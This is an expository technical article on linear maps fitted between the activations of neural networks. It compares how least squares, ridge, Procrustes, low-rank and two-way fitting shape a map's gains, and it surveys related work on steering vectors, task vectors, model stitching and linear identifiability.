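# The structure of linear maps fitted between neural network activations

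## Activations, directions and the maps fitted between them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Two networks that process the same text or pictures produce different activations, often in lists of different lengths. But researchers have repeatedly found that they can predict one network's activations from the other's with a simple map, which multiplies them by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset. Such a map often works between two layers of a single network too. People use these maps to compare networks and to reuse in one model a tool built for another. Any such map amplifies some patterns in its input and shrinks others, and it is not obvious whether this comes from the networks or from the method used to fit the map.

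### Activations and the residual stream

An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so they have one activation per token at every layer. The activations for many inputs form a table, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Fitting a map requires two such tables with matching rows.

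Most language models are transformers, whose design is unusually well suited to linear methods. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a vector at each token called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

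The residual stream also has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect entry 512 to mean the same thing in two models, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. Their activations can't be meaningfully compared entry by entry without a map from one space to the other.

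### Fitting a map

The recipe is short. Choose a layer in the source model, where the map starts, and a layer in the target model, whose activations the map should predict. Run the same text through both. At each token, record the source activation *x* and the target activation *y*. With enough of these pairs, solve for the matrix *M* and the offset *b* that minimise

Σ ‖*Mx* + *b* − *y*‖² + λ‖*M*‖²

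The sum adds the squared fitting errors over all the pairs, where the fitting error is the part of the target activation that the map fails to predict. The last term penalises large coefficients. The fit is ordinary least squares when λ is zero and ridge regression when λ is above zero. Between two spaces of 4,000 dimensions, *M* has 16 million coefficients, and with fewer than 4,000 pairs many matrices fit the data perfectly. The penalty makes the solution unique. The offset makes the result an affine map, but it is commonly called a linear map where the offset makes no difference.

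Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps like this between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, three models from different families, at a layer slightly below the middle of each. They used the activation at the last token of each text. This avoids having to align tokens between models that split the same sentence differently. The text was neutral and had no labels for the concepts they later studied. They also fitted the reverse map separately. *M* has no inverse when the two spaces have different dimensions, and even when the dimensions match, the best predictor of *x* from *y* need not be the inverse of the best predictor of *y* from *x*.

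### Taking a map apart

A matrix with 16 million coefficients is too large to understand by inspection, but the singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into parts that can be interpreted. In two dimensions, a matrix rotates a circle, stretches it by different amounts along two perpendicular lines, and rotates it again, producing an ellipse. The radius of the circle that lands on the ellipse's long axis is the first input direction, and the long axis is the first output direction. The short axis gives the second pair in the same way. The amount of stretch for each pair is its gain, or singular value. If the gains are 3 and 0.5, a source pattern along the first input direction comes out three times as large, and one along the second comes out half as large.

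A map between spaces with thousands of dimensions has thousands of these pairs, and the directions on each side are at right angles to one another. The map's main directions are the ones with the highest gains, and the map discards any input direction with a gain of zero. A pair with a high gain may still account for little of the target's activity, because the source may hardly vary along that input direction.

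A Procrustes map, the best-fitting map that may only rotate or reflect, has no main directions. It sends a circle to a circle of the same size, so its gain is one in every direction. Klabunde and colleagues list what each family of transformations preserves. Rotations and reflections preserve all distances and angles, while a general linear or affine map may preserve neither. The choice of family therefore limits, before any fitting, how much the gain can vary between directions.

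### Concepts as directions

Directions are interesting because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent many features as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. Carrying a concept's direction from one model to another requires only that the weak version hold for that concept.

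The claim that a concept is a direction is ambiguous. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) separates several readings, two of which matter most for maps. A direction can be a displacement, which changes the concept when added to an activation, or a readout, a set of weights that turns an activation into a score. Both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length, so they are easy to confuse, but they change in different ways when the space is stretched. Yao and colleagues also note that some concepts need more than one direction. For example, models have represented the days of the week and the months as circles, which take two dimensions.

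A probe is a readout. Its score for an activation *x* is the weighted sum *w*·*x*, and a good probe gives high scores where the concept is present and low ones where it is absent. (Sparse autoencoders, trained dictionaries that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few interpretable directions, supply readouts for thousands of features at once.)

A steering vector is a displacement added to a model's activations. Researchers usually make one by averaging the activations at some layer over texts that show a behaviour and over texts that lack it, then subtracting the second mean from the first. Adding a positive multiple of this vector while the model runs pushes the model towards the behaviour.

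When a steering vector is the difference between two activations, the map's offset cancels, since (*Mx*₁ + *b*) − (*Mx*₀ + *b*) = *M*(*x*₁ − *x*₀). *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) accordingly uses only the matrix. It reports that vectors for switching the language of a model's replies, when moved between the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which carries steering vectors from small models to large ones, includes the offset in its formula. For a difference of two activations, this seems to be a mistake, or at least an extra push unrelated to the behaviour being steered.

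### Three kinds of task vector

A vector can also represent a whole task, but "task vector" refers to quite different kinds of objects, and a map between activations can be applied to only some of them.

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson tested whether the model compresses the examples into a single activation (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023). They ran a prompt with examples and a dummy query, and copied the activation at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They called this copy a task vector. Then they ran the model on only a new query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's activation with the vector. Across 18 simple tasks and models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept around 80–90% of the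 accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without examples or the vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples put verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a gerund task, the model produced the gerund 95% of the time.

All of those tasks had one-token answers. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* and found limits. In Gemma 3, for two counting tasks out of 14 simple ones, the vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy with 32 examples in the prompt. The vectors also formed only at certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. A linear probe could still identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, so a task can be readable from an activation that doesn't help the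 model perform it.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then gave the model prompts with scrambled answers, swapped in one head's average at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they selected the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. Adding it about a third of the way up the network raised accuracy on six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding a layer's average activation instead raised it to only 9.5%, so most of the gain came from selecting the heads. These percentages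 count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) were the first to use the name "task vector", in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Their task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning (further training on one task) minus its weights before. Subtracting such a vector can remove a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the task vector from the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with almost no loss in general language modelling. Hendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they borrowed the term. It is still used for differences in weights, for instance in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025).

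A weight-space task vector has one entry for each of the model's parameters, which can number in the billions, so a map between two layers cannot be applied to it. The vectors of Hendel and colleagues and of Todd and colleagues have the same width as the residual stream, so the map can be applied to them. These two kinds of vector are still not interchangeable, because Hendel and colleagues' replaces an activation, while Todd and colleagues' is added to one.

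### From word translation to stitched networks

Linear maps between learned spaces are older than large language models. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text, so that words from similar contexts got similar vectors. In a two-dimensional plot, which they rotated by hand to bring out the likeness, the words for one to five formed much the same pattern in both languages. They used least squares to fit a matrix that mapped the English vectors of the 5,000 most frequent words to the vectors of their Spanish translations. To translate a new word, they multiplied its English vector by the matrix and looked for the nearest Spanish one. On the next 1,000 words, the nearest word was correct 33% of the time, and 53% when they trained the word vectors on several billion words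 of news. In that larger experiment, the correct word was among the top five for 75% of the words. The abstract's figure of almost 90% matches their result on roughly half the test words, the ones whose mapped vectors landed close to some Spanish word.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, pointed out that it was inconsistent to fit the map by minimising squared distance but look words up by comparing angles. They gave every word vector a length of one and allowed only rotations and reflections, which they enforced by taking the SVD of the matrix and setting every singular value to one. With 300-dimensional vectors, the top candidate was right 39.0% of the time, against 30.4% for the unrestricted map. They changed both the vectors and the map, so the gain cannot be attributed to the restriction on the map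 alone. But the unrestricted map got worse as the number of dimensions grew, falling to 20.7% at 700, while the restricted map held steady, which looks a lot like overfitting. A single matrix also does not fit a whole vocabulary exactly. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate maps to different neighbourhoods of words and found that the maps differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were.

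Work in computer vision used a stricter test, in which the mapped activations had to work inside another network. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, AlexNet, through a trained linear layer. The hybrid got more than 99% of images wrong without that layer. When the networks were joined after the first layer, adding the trained layer reduced the error to 43%, the same as AlexNet on its own. When they were joined after the fifth layer, the error was 50% if the other network had trained on the same images as AlexNet and 65% if it had trained on a collection of scenes.

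Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a general method of comparison. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the error of the intact network that supplies the later layers. When the two networks differed only in their random starting points, the penalty was close to zero at every layer. When one had learned its features with labels and the other without, the penalty was at most about 5 percentage points. An untrained network stitched to a trained one did badly, especially at deep layers, which suggests that the stitching layer was not simply learning the task. A low penalty can still have explanations other than shared content.

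These methods fit maps with different objectives. Lenc and Vedaldi trained their maps to keep the network's final answer correct, as did Bansal and colleagues, whereas the word-translation maps, like those of Sadeghi and Becker, are fitted to reproduce the target vectors. A map can do better on one objective and worse on the other. When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps to undo the flipping of an image, the map that reproduced deeper activations more closely led to less accurate classification.

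Two questions therefore remain about any map that fits well. The first is whether its structure comes from the fitting method, the statistics of the activations, or what the two networks have in common. The second is whether its main directions reflect content that both networks contain and use, or only what is predictable in one from the other.

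## How the fitting method shapes the map

The fitting method alone can determine which directions a map amplifies. Least squares and Procrustes can produce maps with very different singular values from the same activations, even when both are applied correctly. A small artificial example shows why.

Let *s*, *u* and *v* be three independent features of the input, each with mean zero and variance one. The source activation is (3*s*, *u*), and the target activation is (0.5*s*, 2.4*u* + 3.2*v*). Both activations contain *s*, though it is six times larger in the source, so a map from source to target can predict the first target coordinate perfectly. Both also contain *u*, but the target mixes it with *v*, which the source lacks. The second target coordinate has a variance of 16, of which 5.76 comes from *u* and 10.24 from *v*, so a map can predict at most 36% of that variance.

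### Least squares

Assume for now that the activations have a mean of zero. Three matrices then hold everything that matters to a linear fit. The source covariance *S* is the average of *xx*ᵀ, and the target covariance *T* is the average of *yy*ᵀ. The cross-covariance *K*, the average of *yx*ᵀ, records how each target coordinate varies with each source coordinate. When the squared error is as small as possible, the fitting error has no correlation with any source coordinate, because otherwise a change to *M* could remove the correlated part. So the average of (*y* − *Mx*)*x*ᵀ is zero, which means that *K* = *MS*, and

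*M* = *KS*⁻¹

The least-squares map *M* is the cross-covariance times the inverse of the source covariance. The offset *b*, which accounts for nonzero means, is the target mean minus *M* times the source mean.

In the example, *S* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, *K* has 1.5 and 2.4, and all other entries are zero. The gains are 1.5/9 = 0.167 for *s* and 2.4/1 = 2.4 for *u*. The gain for *u* is 14 times as large, even though the map predicts *u* less well than *s*.

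This happens because a gain combines a correlation with a difference in scale. For one pair of coordinates,

gain = correlation × (target standard deviation ÷ source standard deviation)

For *s* the gain is 1 × 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17, and for *u* it is 0.6 × 4/1 = 2.4. The matrix version is *M* = *T*^½ *P* *S*^−½, where *P* is the cross-covariance after rescaling both sides to have unit variance in every direction. The singular values of *P* are the canonical correlations, here 1 for *s* and 0.6 for *u*, which is the reverse of the order of the gains. A high gain in *M* can come from a strong correlation, high target variance or low source variance, and the singular values of *M* alone can't distinguish these.

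A partial remedy is to multiply each gain by the source's standard deviation along its input direction. The product is the size of the target activity the map predicts from that direction, which is 0.5 for *s* and 2.4 for *u*. Dividing by the target's standard deviation then recovers the correlation. The arithmetic is this simple only because the example's directions line up with its coordinates. In real activations, *S* and *T* also change the directions, so a singular vector of *M* may mix several strongly and weakly correlated patterns.

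### When the data do not settle the map

With fewer pairs than source dimensions, *S* has no inverse. The *n* centred pairs span at most *n* − 1 source directions. They don't determine what the map does to the others, because adding to *M* any matrix that sends the spanned directions to zero leaves every prediction on the fitting data unchanged. The pseudoinverse is usually used to choose the solution with the smallest norm. This solution sends every source direction orthogonal to the span to zero, so a steering vector computed on other texts loses any component orthogonal to the span.

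The number of pairs can be much larger than the number of texts or images. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, used the pseudoinverse to fit maps between image classifiers from only 100 images, but each image supplied many pairs because they applied the same map at every position in the image. A language-model map that uses only the last token gets one pair per text.

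A rotation preserves length, so it can't shrink the unspanned directions to zero. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits rotations between a model's activations for the same 750 claims in English and in another language, in spaces of at least 3,072 dimensions. After centring, the claims determine the rotation on at most 749 directions and leave it undetermined on more than 2,300. Two programs could therefore return matrices that differ on those remaining directions but are both correct.

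### Ridge regression

The ridge penalty λ applies to a sum over all pairs, so its effect depends on how many there are. Writing κ for λ/*n*, the penalty per pair, the solution is

*M* = *K*(*S* + κ*I*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. Along a principal direction of the source with variance σ², ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by σ²/(σ² + κ). With κ = 1, the factor is 0.9 for the first source coordinate and 0.5 for the second, so the gains fall to 0.15 and 1.2. The map has halved its largest gain, even though the two networks and their activations are the same as before.

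In practice the shrinkage is usually an improvement. When the source barely varies along some direction, least squares divides by a tiny variance, so a chance correlation can produce a huge coefficient. A linear probe is a map with a single row, so it can have the same problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares probes for a person's year of birth in Llama-2-7B with a direction trained on the effects of interventions. The least-squares probe was 84.7° from that direction, almost a right angle, while the best ridge probe was 26.3° away. The activations also had several orders of magnitude more variance along the ridge directions. The comparison slightly favors ridge, because the penalty was chosen using intervention data, and too large a penalty made the probe worse again.

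The effect of a given ridge penalty κ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker report an average variance per dimension, within one class of texts, of about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. With κ = 1, ridge would remove about 99% of the gain along a typical LLaMA direction and have almost no effect in Gemma. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) therefore sets the penalty to 1% of the average variance along the source's directions. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tries 11 values and keeps the one that gives the best predictions when each prompt is left out of the fit in turn.

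As the penalty grows, *S* matters less and the map approaches *K*/κ. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that this links ridge to Procrustes, which uses only *K*. In the example, the gain for *u* is 14.4 times the gain for *s* under least squares, 8 times with κ = 1, and close to 1.6 times with a very large penalty. With no penalty, the gain is proportional to the correlation times the target's scale divided by the source's, while with a very large penalty it is nearly proportional to the correlation times both scales. With different numbers, increasing the penalty could reverse the order of the two directions, so a claim about a ridge map's main directions needs to include the penalty.

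### Procrustes maps

A Procrustes map *Q* minimises the same squared error, but it can only rotate or reflect. Expanding the average of ‖*Qx* − *y*‖² gives the source's total variance, plus the target's, minus twice the trace of *Q*ᵀ*K*. A rotation cannot change the first two terms, so the best one makes the trace as large as possible. Take the SVD of the cross-covariance, *K* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and set every singular value to one:

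*Q* = *UV*ᵀ

In the example, *K* is already diagonal with positive entries, so *Q* is the identity and both gains are one. The map matches the directions correctly but does not fit their scale. Its mean squared error is 18.45, worse than the 16.25 from always predicting the target's mean. Allowing one overall scale factor, here 0.39, reduces the error to 14.73.

Scale still affects which directions the rotation matches. The singular values of *K* are covariances, and the rotation favors the large ones. Where the covariance is zero, the choice is arbitrary. If the second target coordinate held only *v*, least squares would give *u* a gain of zero, while a Procrustes map would still give it a gain of one, with an arbitrary sign. When the two spaces have different widths, Murphy and Brostow's version drops the directions it cannot match and rotates the rest.

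A rotation can be better for transferring directions, even though its squared error is poor. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) transferred steering vectors from a concept library built on Gemma into several layers of a Llama model. Procrustes did best at every layer among the methods compared, with steering faithfulness 5.6 points below that of vectors made in the Llama model itself. Linear regression was weaker and less consistent. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, similarly found that rotations were better for finding matching sentences, while affine maps did better on squared error.

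Stretching is correct in this example. Moving the source by (1, 1) raises *s* by a third and *u* by one. The target then changes by (0.167, 2.4), exactly as least squares predicts, while the rotation predicts (1, 1). If rotations perform better in practice, it is probably because thousands of separate gains are hard to estimate, or because the two spaces already have similar scales.

Murphy and Brostow tested a compromise. It first rescales the source to unit variance in every direction, then rotates, then restores the target's own variances:

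*M* = *T*^½ *Q* *S*^−½

Here the rotation *Q* is fitted to the rescaled data, which gives the least-squares formula with every canonical correlation set to one. In the example, this gives gains of 0.167 and 4. The map overstates *u* because the second target coordinate is treated as if it were fully predictable from the source.

They fitted the maps on vectors for 6,000 words in 17 language models. Each vector was the direction at a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, so these were not maps between activations. For 300 other words, they compared the side effects of steering with a mapped vector to those of steering with the target model's own vector. In late layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.72 for plain rotation, 0.77 for the compromise and 0.78 for ridge. At middle depth, the correlations were 0.78, 0.84 and 0.85, respectively.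 Most of what ridge added to a rotation was therefore rescaling that could be computed from each model's own covariance, without further information about how the two models relate.

### Low-rank maps

A low-rank map sends all but a few source directions to zero, so it has fewer coefficients to estimate. The directions it keeps are not necessarily the ones that matter, because they depend on the method used to choose them. In the example, three common methods each keep a different direction when the rank is one.

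*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) uses reduced-rank regression to predict brain recordings from language-model activations. The method fits a ridge map *M*, takes the SVD of its predictions, and keeps the *k* target directions in which the predictions vary most. If the columns of *V*ₖ are these directions, the low-rank map is *V*ₖ*V*ₖᵀ*M*. The paper then fits a new ridge map on the matching source directions. In the example, the predictions have variance 0.25 from *s* and 5.76 from *u*, so a rank-one map keeps *u* and drops *s*, even though *s* can be predicted perfectly.

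The same work compares this with principal component analysis, which selects the source directions of greatest variance without using the target. The source varies most along 3*s*, so the resulting map keeps *s* and drops *u*.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce the dimension of both the source and target activations before fitting the map. They want to transfer a skill such as step-by-step reasoning between models of different sizes, using far fewer prompts than there are dimensions. They find the top *k* directions of each model's activations with a separate SVD, then fit a *k*-by-*k* matrix between the two sets by least squares. With *k* = 1 in the example, the source keeps its *s* coordinate and the target keeps the coordinate with *u* and *v*. These are unrelated, so the fitted map is zero. A larger *k* avoids this as long as both sets include the same content, and Balasubramanian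 and colleagues choose *k* by testing on held-out problems. Still, a direction may be missing from such a map because it was too weak in one model to be among the top *k*.

### Maps trained to undo each other

Forward and reverse maps that are fitted separately can be far from inverses of each other, as the example shows. The least-squares map from target to source has gains of 6 for *s* and 0.15 for *u*, so a round trip multiplies *s* by 0.167 × 6 = 1 and *u* by 2.4 × 0.15 = 0.36. For a single pair of coordinates, the product of the forward and reverse gains is always the squared correlation. Least squares shrinks predictions towards the mean when the input doesn't fully determine the output, so content that passes through both maps shrinks twice.

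Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, the source of the language-switching experiment described earlier, train the two maps together so that each undoes the other. With *F* as the forward map and *G* as the reverse one, they minimise the average of

‖*F*(*x*) − *y*‖² + ‖*G*(*y*) − *x*‖² + α‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖² + α‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖²

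The first two terms are ordinary fits. The last two, weighted by α, penalise failure to return to the starting point. The maps have no simple closed formula, so Chen and colleagues train them by gradient descent. They tried several values of α and settled on 1.

For *s* in the example, gains of 0.167 and 6 make all four terms zero. For *u*, with α = 1, the forward gain rises from 2.4 to about 2.77 and the reverse gain from 0.15 to about 0.34. Their product is 0.94, so a vector that makes the round trip comes back almost unchanged, although the source still predicts only 36% of the target coordinate's variance. The training objective produces the extra gain without any increase in shared content.

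Real maps show something similar. Chen and colleagues mapped activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into the 9-billion-parameter one and let the larger model finish the computation. Its prediction loss was 39% above its normal level. When they mapped the activations into the larger model's space and back again, the smaller model's loss was 2.53, compared with 2.52 without any map. The larger space has enough room to hold a recoverable copy of the smaller model's activations, even if the larger model can't make full use of them.

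These are the results for the main methods on the example, with the mean squared fitting error of each:

| Method | Gain for *s* | Gain for *u* | Fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the mean | 0 | 0 | 16.25 |
| Least squares | 0.167 | 2.4 | 10.24 |
| Ridge, κ = 1 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 11.68 |
| Procrustes | 1 | 1 | 18.45 |
| Rescale, rotate, restore | 0.167 | 4 | 12.80 |
| Reduced-rank regression, rank 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 10.49 |
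| Two-way, α = 1 | 0.167 | 2.77 | 10.38 |

### Which text and which tokens

*S*, *T* and *K* are averages over a particular collection of text, so a map describes two networks as they behave on that text. Suppose *u* and *v* are topics that tend to appear together in the fitting data, with a correlation of 0.5. The covariance between the second coordinates becomes 2.4 + 3.2 × 0.5 = 4, and the least-squares gain rises from 2.4 to 4. The source still doesn't contain *v*, so the map predicts it from *u*, and this prediction will fail on text where one topic appears without the other.

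How much this matters for real models depends on the variety and amount of text. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* fitted maps between every ordered pair of 11 models, using either 600 prompts from one of nine domains, 600 prompts spread evenly over all nine, or all 5,400 prompts. At every depth, the map from all 5,400 prompts did as well across the nine domains as the specialist maps did, each on its own domain. It also beat the map from 600 mixed prompts, which covered the same domains, so the advantage came from having more prompts in each. For these models, one map could therefore serve all nine domains without an obvious compromise, given enough prompts from each.

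A map can also be applied to tokens that its fitting data never contained. Chen and colleagues fitted theirs on 180,000 samples of ordinary web text and left out all special tokens. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for switching languages, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format caused this. They had computed the formatting vectors at the end of prompts containing the markers that separate speakers in a conversation, which web text almost never includes. However, some of the instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, which is enough by itself to make the vectors noisy.

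The choice of token positions matters in a similar way. Sadeghi and Becker use only the last token, as do Balasubramanian and colleagues. Its activation may reflect the whole text, but also the prediction of what comes next. Chen and colleagues use every ordinary token, which yields tens of millions of pairs, but many come from neighbouring tokens and are partly redundant. Zhou and colleagues average over each sentence, giving later tokens more weight. Their rotations still transferred facts when applied to a single word in the middle of a prompt, so a map can work at positions unlike the ones it was fitted on. This result comes from small monolingual models, though, and may not hold elsewhere.

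### Centring and very large activations

Leaving out the offset can change the fitted map substantially, because the averages in *K* then include the product of the two means, which can be much larger than the covariances. Suppose the source in the example has a mean of (10, 0) and the target a mean of (0, 10). The product adds 100 to the entry of *K* that connects the first source coordinate to the second target coordinate. The best rotation is then a turn of about 88 degrees, which sends *s* almost entirely onto the coordinate that holds *u* and *v*. If the means are subtracted first, the best rotation is the identity again. This is why *Fair Fact-Checking* centres the activations for each language before fitting. Balasubramanian and colleagues' formulas don't subtract the means, so some of their *k* directions probably represent the mean.

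This problem is severe in language models because a few of their activations are enormous. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. These values occur at a single token position and are nearly the same for every input. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance there, while in the other models it took hundreds.

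Centring removes an outlier coordinate if its value is constant. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that, late in the training of Qwen3-style models, the largest outliers come mostly from a mean that all activations share. But the value is constant only across inputs and jumps between token positions. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that one token's activation vector can be so much longer than the rest that it creates a dominant singular value in the activation matrix. Fitting a map only on last tokens may exclude that token entirely, whereas fitting on all tokens includes it from every text.

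A single very large coordinate can dominate a measured fit. Suppose one coordinate of the target equals 8,000 at the first of 512 tokens and zero at the others, while 1,535 other coordinates each have a variance of one. The large coordinate has a variance of about 125,000, or 99% of the total. A map that only detects the first token would therefore explain 99% of the target's variance without capturing anything about the text.

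Outlier coordinates affect some fitting methods more than others. In least squares, each row of *M* is a separate regression for one target coordinate, so a huge target coordinate distorts the score but doesn't change the other rows. Ridge also fits each row separately, but the rows usually share a penalty. If that penalty is 1% of the source's average variance and the source has an outlier like the one above, κ is about 0.8, which cuts the gains along ordinary directions almost in half. A Procrustes map aligns the largest covariances first, and a low-rank map uses its first direction for the outlier.

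A simple precaution is to exclude special tokens, as Chen and colleagues did, which removes some of the positions where these values occur. Another is to divide each activation by its length, as *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* does. This stops one long activation from outweighing the others, although a single coordinate can still dominate within each. A cruder option is to delete the largest directions. When Murphy and Brostow removed the top ten before fitting their rotations, the match with the target's own vectors got slightly worse. But in late layers, their word vectors had outlier coordinates in only 2 of 17 models, compared with 7 of 17 for activations, so deletion might help more with maps between activations.

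### Matching activations or matching answers

All the methods so far fit the target's activations. Balogh and Jelasity call this direct matching, and contrast it with task loss matching, in which only the final answer counts, as in Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrid networks. For an input with the correct label *c*, let *g* be the part of the target network after the join and *L* the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. The two objectives are to minimise the average of

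‖*Mx* + *b* − *y*‖ (direct matching)

*L*(*g*(*Mx* + *b*), *c*) (task loss matching)

The target's own activation *y* doesn't appear in the second line. Suppose that the later layers in the example read only the first coordinate and turn it into a probability that *s* is positive, and that the correct label is whether *s* is positive. The task loss then places no constraint on the second row of the map. It doesn't favour a gain of 0.167 for *s* either. A larger gain makes every correct answer more confident and so lowers the loss, so the gain keeps growing for as long as training continues. The singular values of such a map may depend more on how long the map was trained than on the networks. Balogh and Jelasity found that task loss matching tends to produce activations unlike any that the target network normally has.

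A third option is to train the map so that the target network gives the same output from the mapped activation as from its own. This is closely related to matching activations directly. For small fitting errors *e*, the loss is roughly *e*ᵀ*He*, where the matrix *H* describes how sensitive the output is to an error in each direction. If *H* were the same for every input, the least-squares map would minimise this loss whatever *H* was, because no other linear map predicts any target direction better. Other maps would do equally well if the output ignored some directions. The two methods can give different maps when sensitivity varies between inputs, when errors are large, or when the map is restricted to a rotation or to low rank and so has to accept larger errors in some directions to reduce them in others.

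Researchers often choose a fitting method based on how much computation it takes. Training on a language model's predictions requires passing gradients back through all its later layers, while direct matching needs only stored activations. Chen and colleagues judged that training on predictions took more computation than their purpose required, and found direct matching with squared error sufficient. Balogh and Jelasity used both methods, starting from the direct-matching solution and then training on the task for 30 epochs. Their task-trained maps therefore began as good predictors of the target's activations, and training moved them away from those activations only because this improved the answers.

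## Why a linear map between two models can fit, and where it stops fitting

A linear map can predict well on new text only if the two networks' activations are related. When a map does work, the networks must have arrived at similar activations despite different random starting weights, and often different sizes and training data. There are two main explanations. One is a theorem about the last layer, which starts from the networks' outputs. The other, which applies to every layer, is the hypothesis that networks learn the same features but store them in different coordinates. The theorem holds only under strict conditions, and the evidence for shared features is weaker than it first appears.

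### Models with the same outputs

A language model's last step turns its final activation *x* into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The model has one vector per token, called the token's unembedding. If *a*ᵢ is the unembedding of token *i*, the token's score, or logit, is *x*·*a*ᵢ, and its probability is proportional to exp(*x*·*a*ᵢ). Let *y* be a second model's final activation on the same text, and *b*ᵢ its unembeddings.

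Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities on every text, an invertible matrix turns one model's final activations into the other's. They call this property linear identifiability. The proof is short:

1. Take any two tokens *i* and *j*. The models agree on both probabilities, so they also agree on the ratio between them.
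2. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of the ratio is *x*·(*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ) in the first model and *y*·(*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ) in the second, so these two numbers are equal.
3. If the activations have *m* entries, choose *m* pairs of tokens. Put the differences *a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ into the columns of a matrix *A*, and the differences *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ into the columns of *B*. Then *A*ᵀ*x* = *B*ᵀ*y* on every text.
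4. If both matrices are invertible, *y* = (*B*ᵀ)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*x*. The matrix in front of *x* is the same for every text, so it is a single linear map.

Suppose there are three tokens and two entries per activation. Let *A* be the identity, so that the first model's activation (*x*₁, *x*₂) lists two log-ratios, and let *B* have the columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). Both models have the same two log-ratios, so 2*y*₁ = *x*₁ and *y*₁ + *y*₂ = *x*₂. The second model's activation is therefore *y* = (*x*₁/2, *x*₂ − *x*₁/2), which represents the same log-ratios in different coordinates.

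The map depends only on the unembeddings, so in principle one could compute it without running either model on any text. But the theorem places no limit on the map's gains. Multiplying any model's final activations by an invertible matrix *C* and its unembeddings by (*C*ᵀ)⁻¹ leaves every logit unchanged, whatever the gains of *C*. Two models with identical outputs could therefore differ by a map that amplifies one direction a thousand times more than another. If real maps between final layers have milder gains, this must result from how training works, because identical outputs don't require it.

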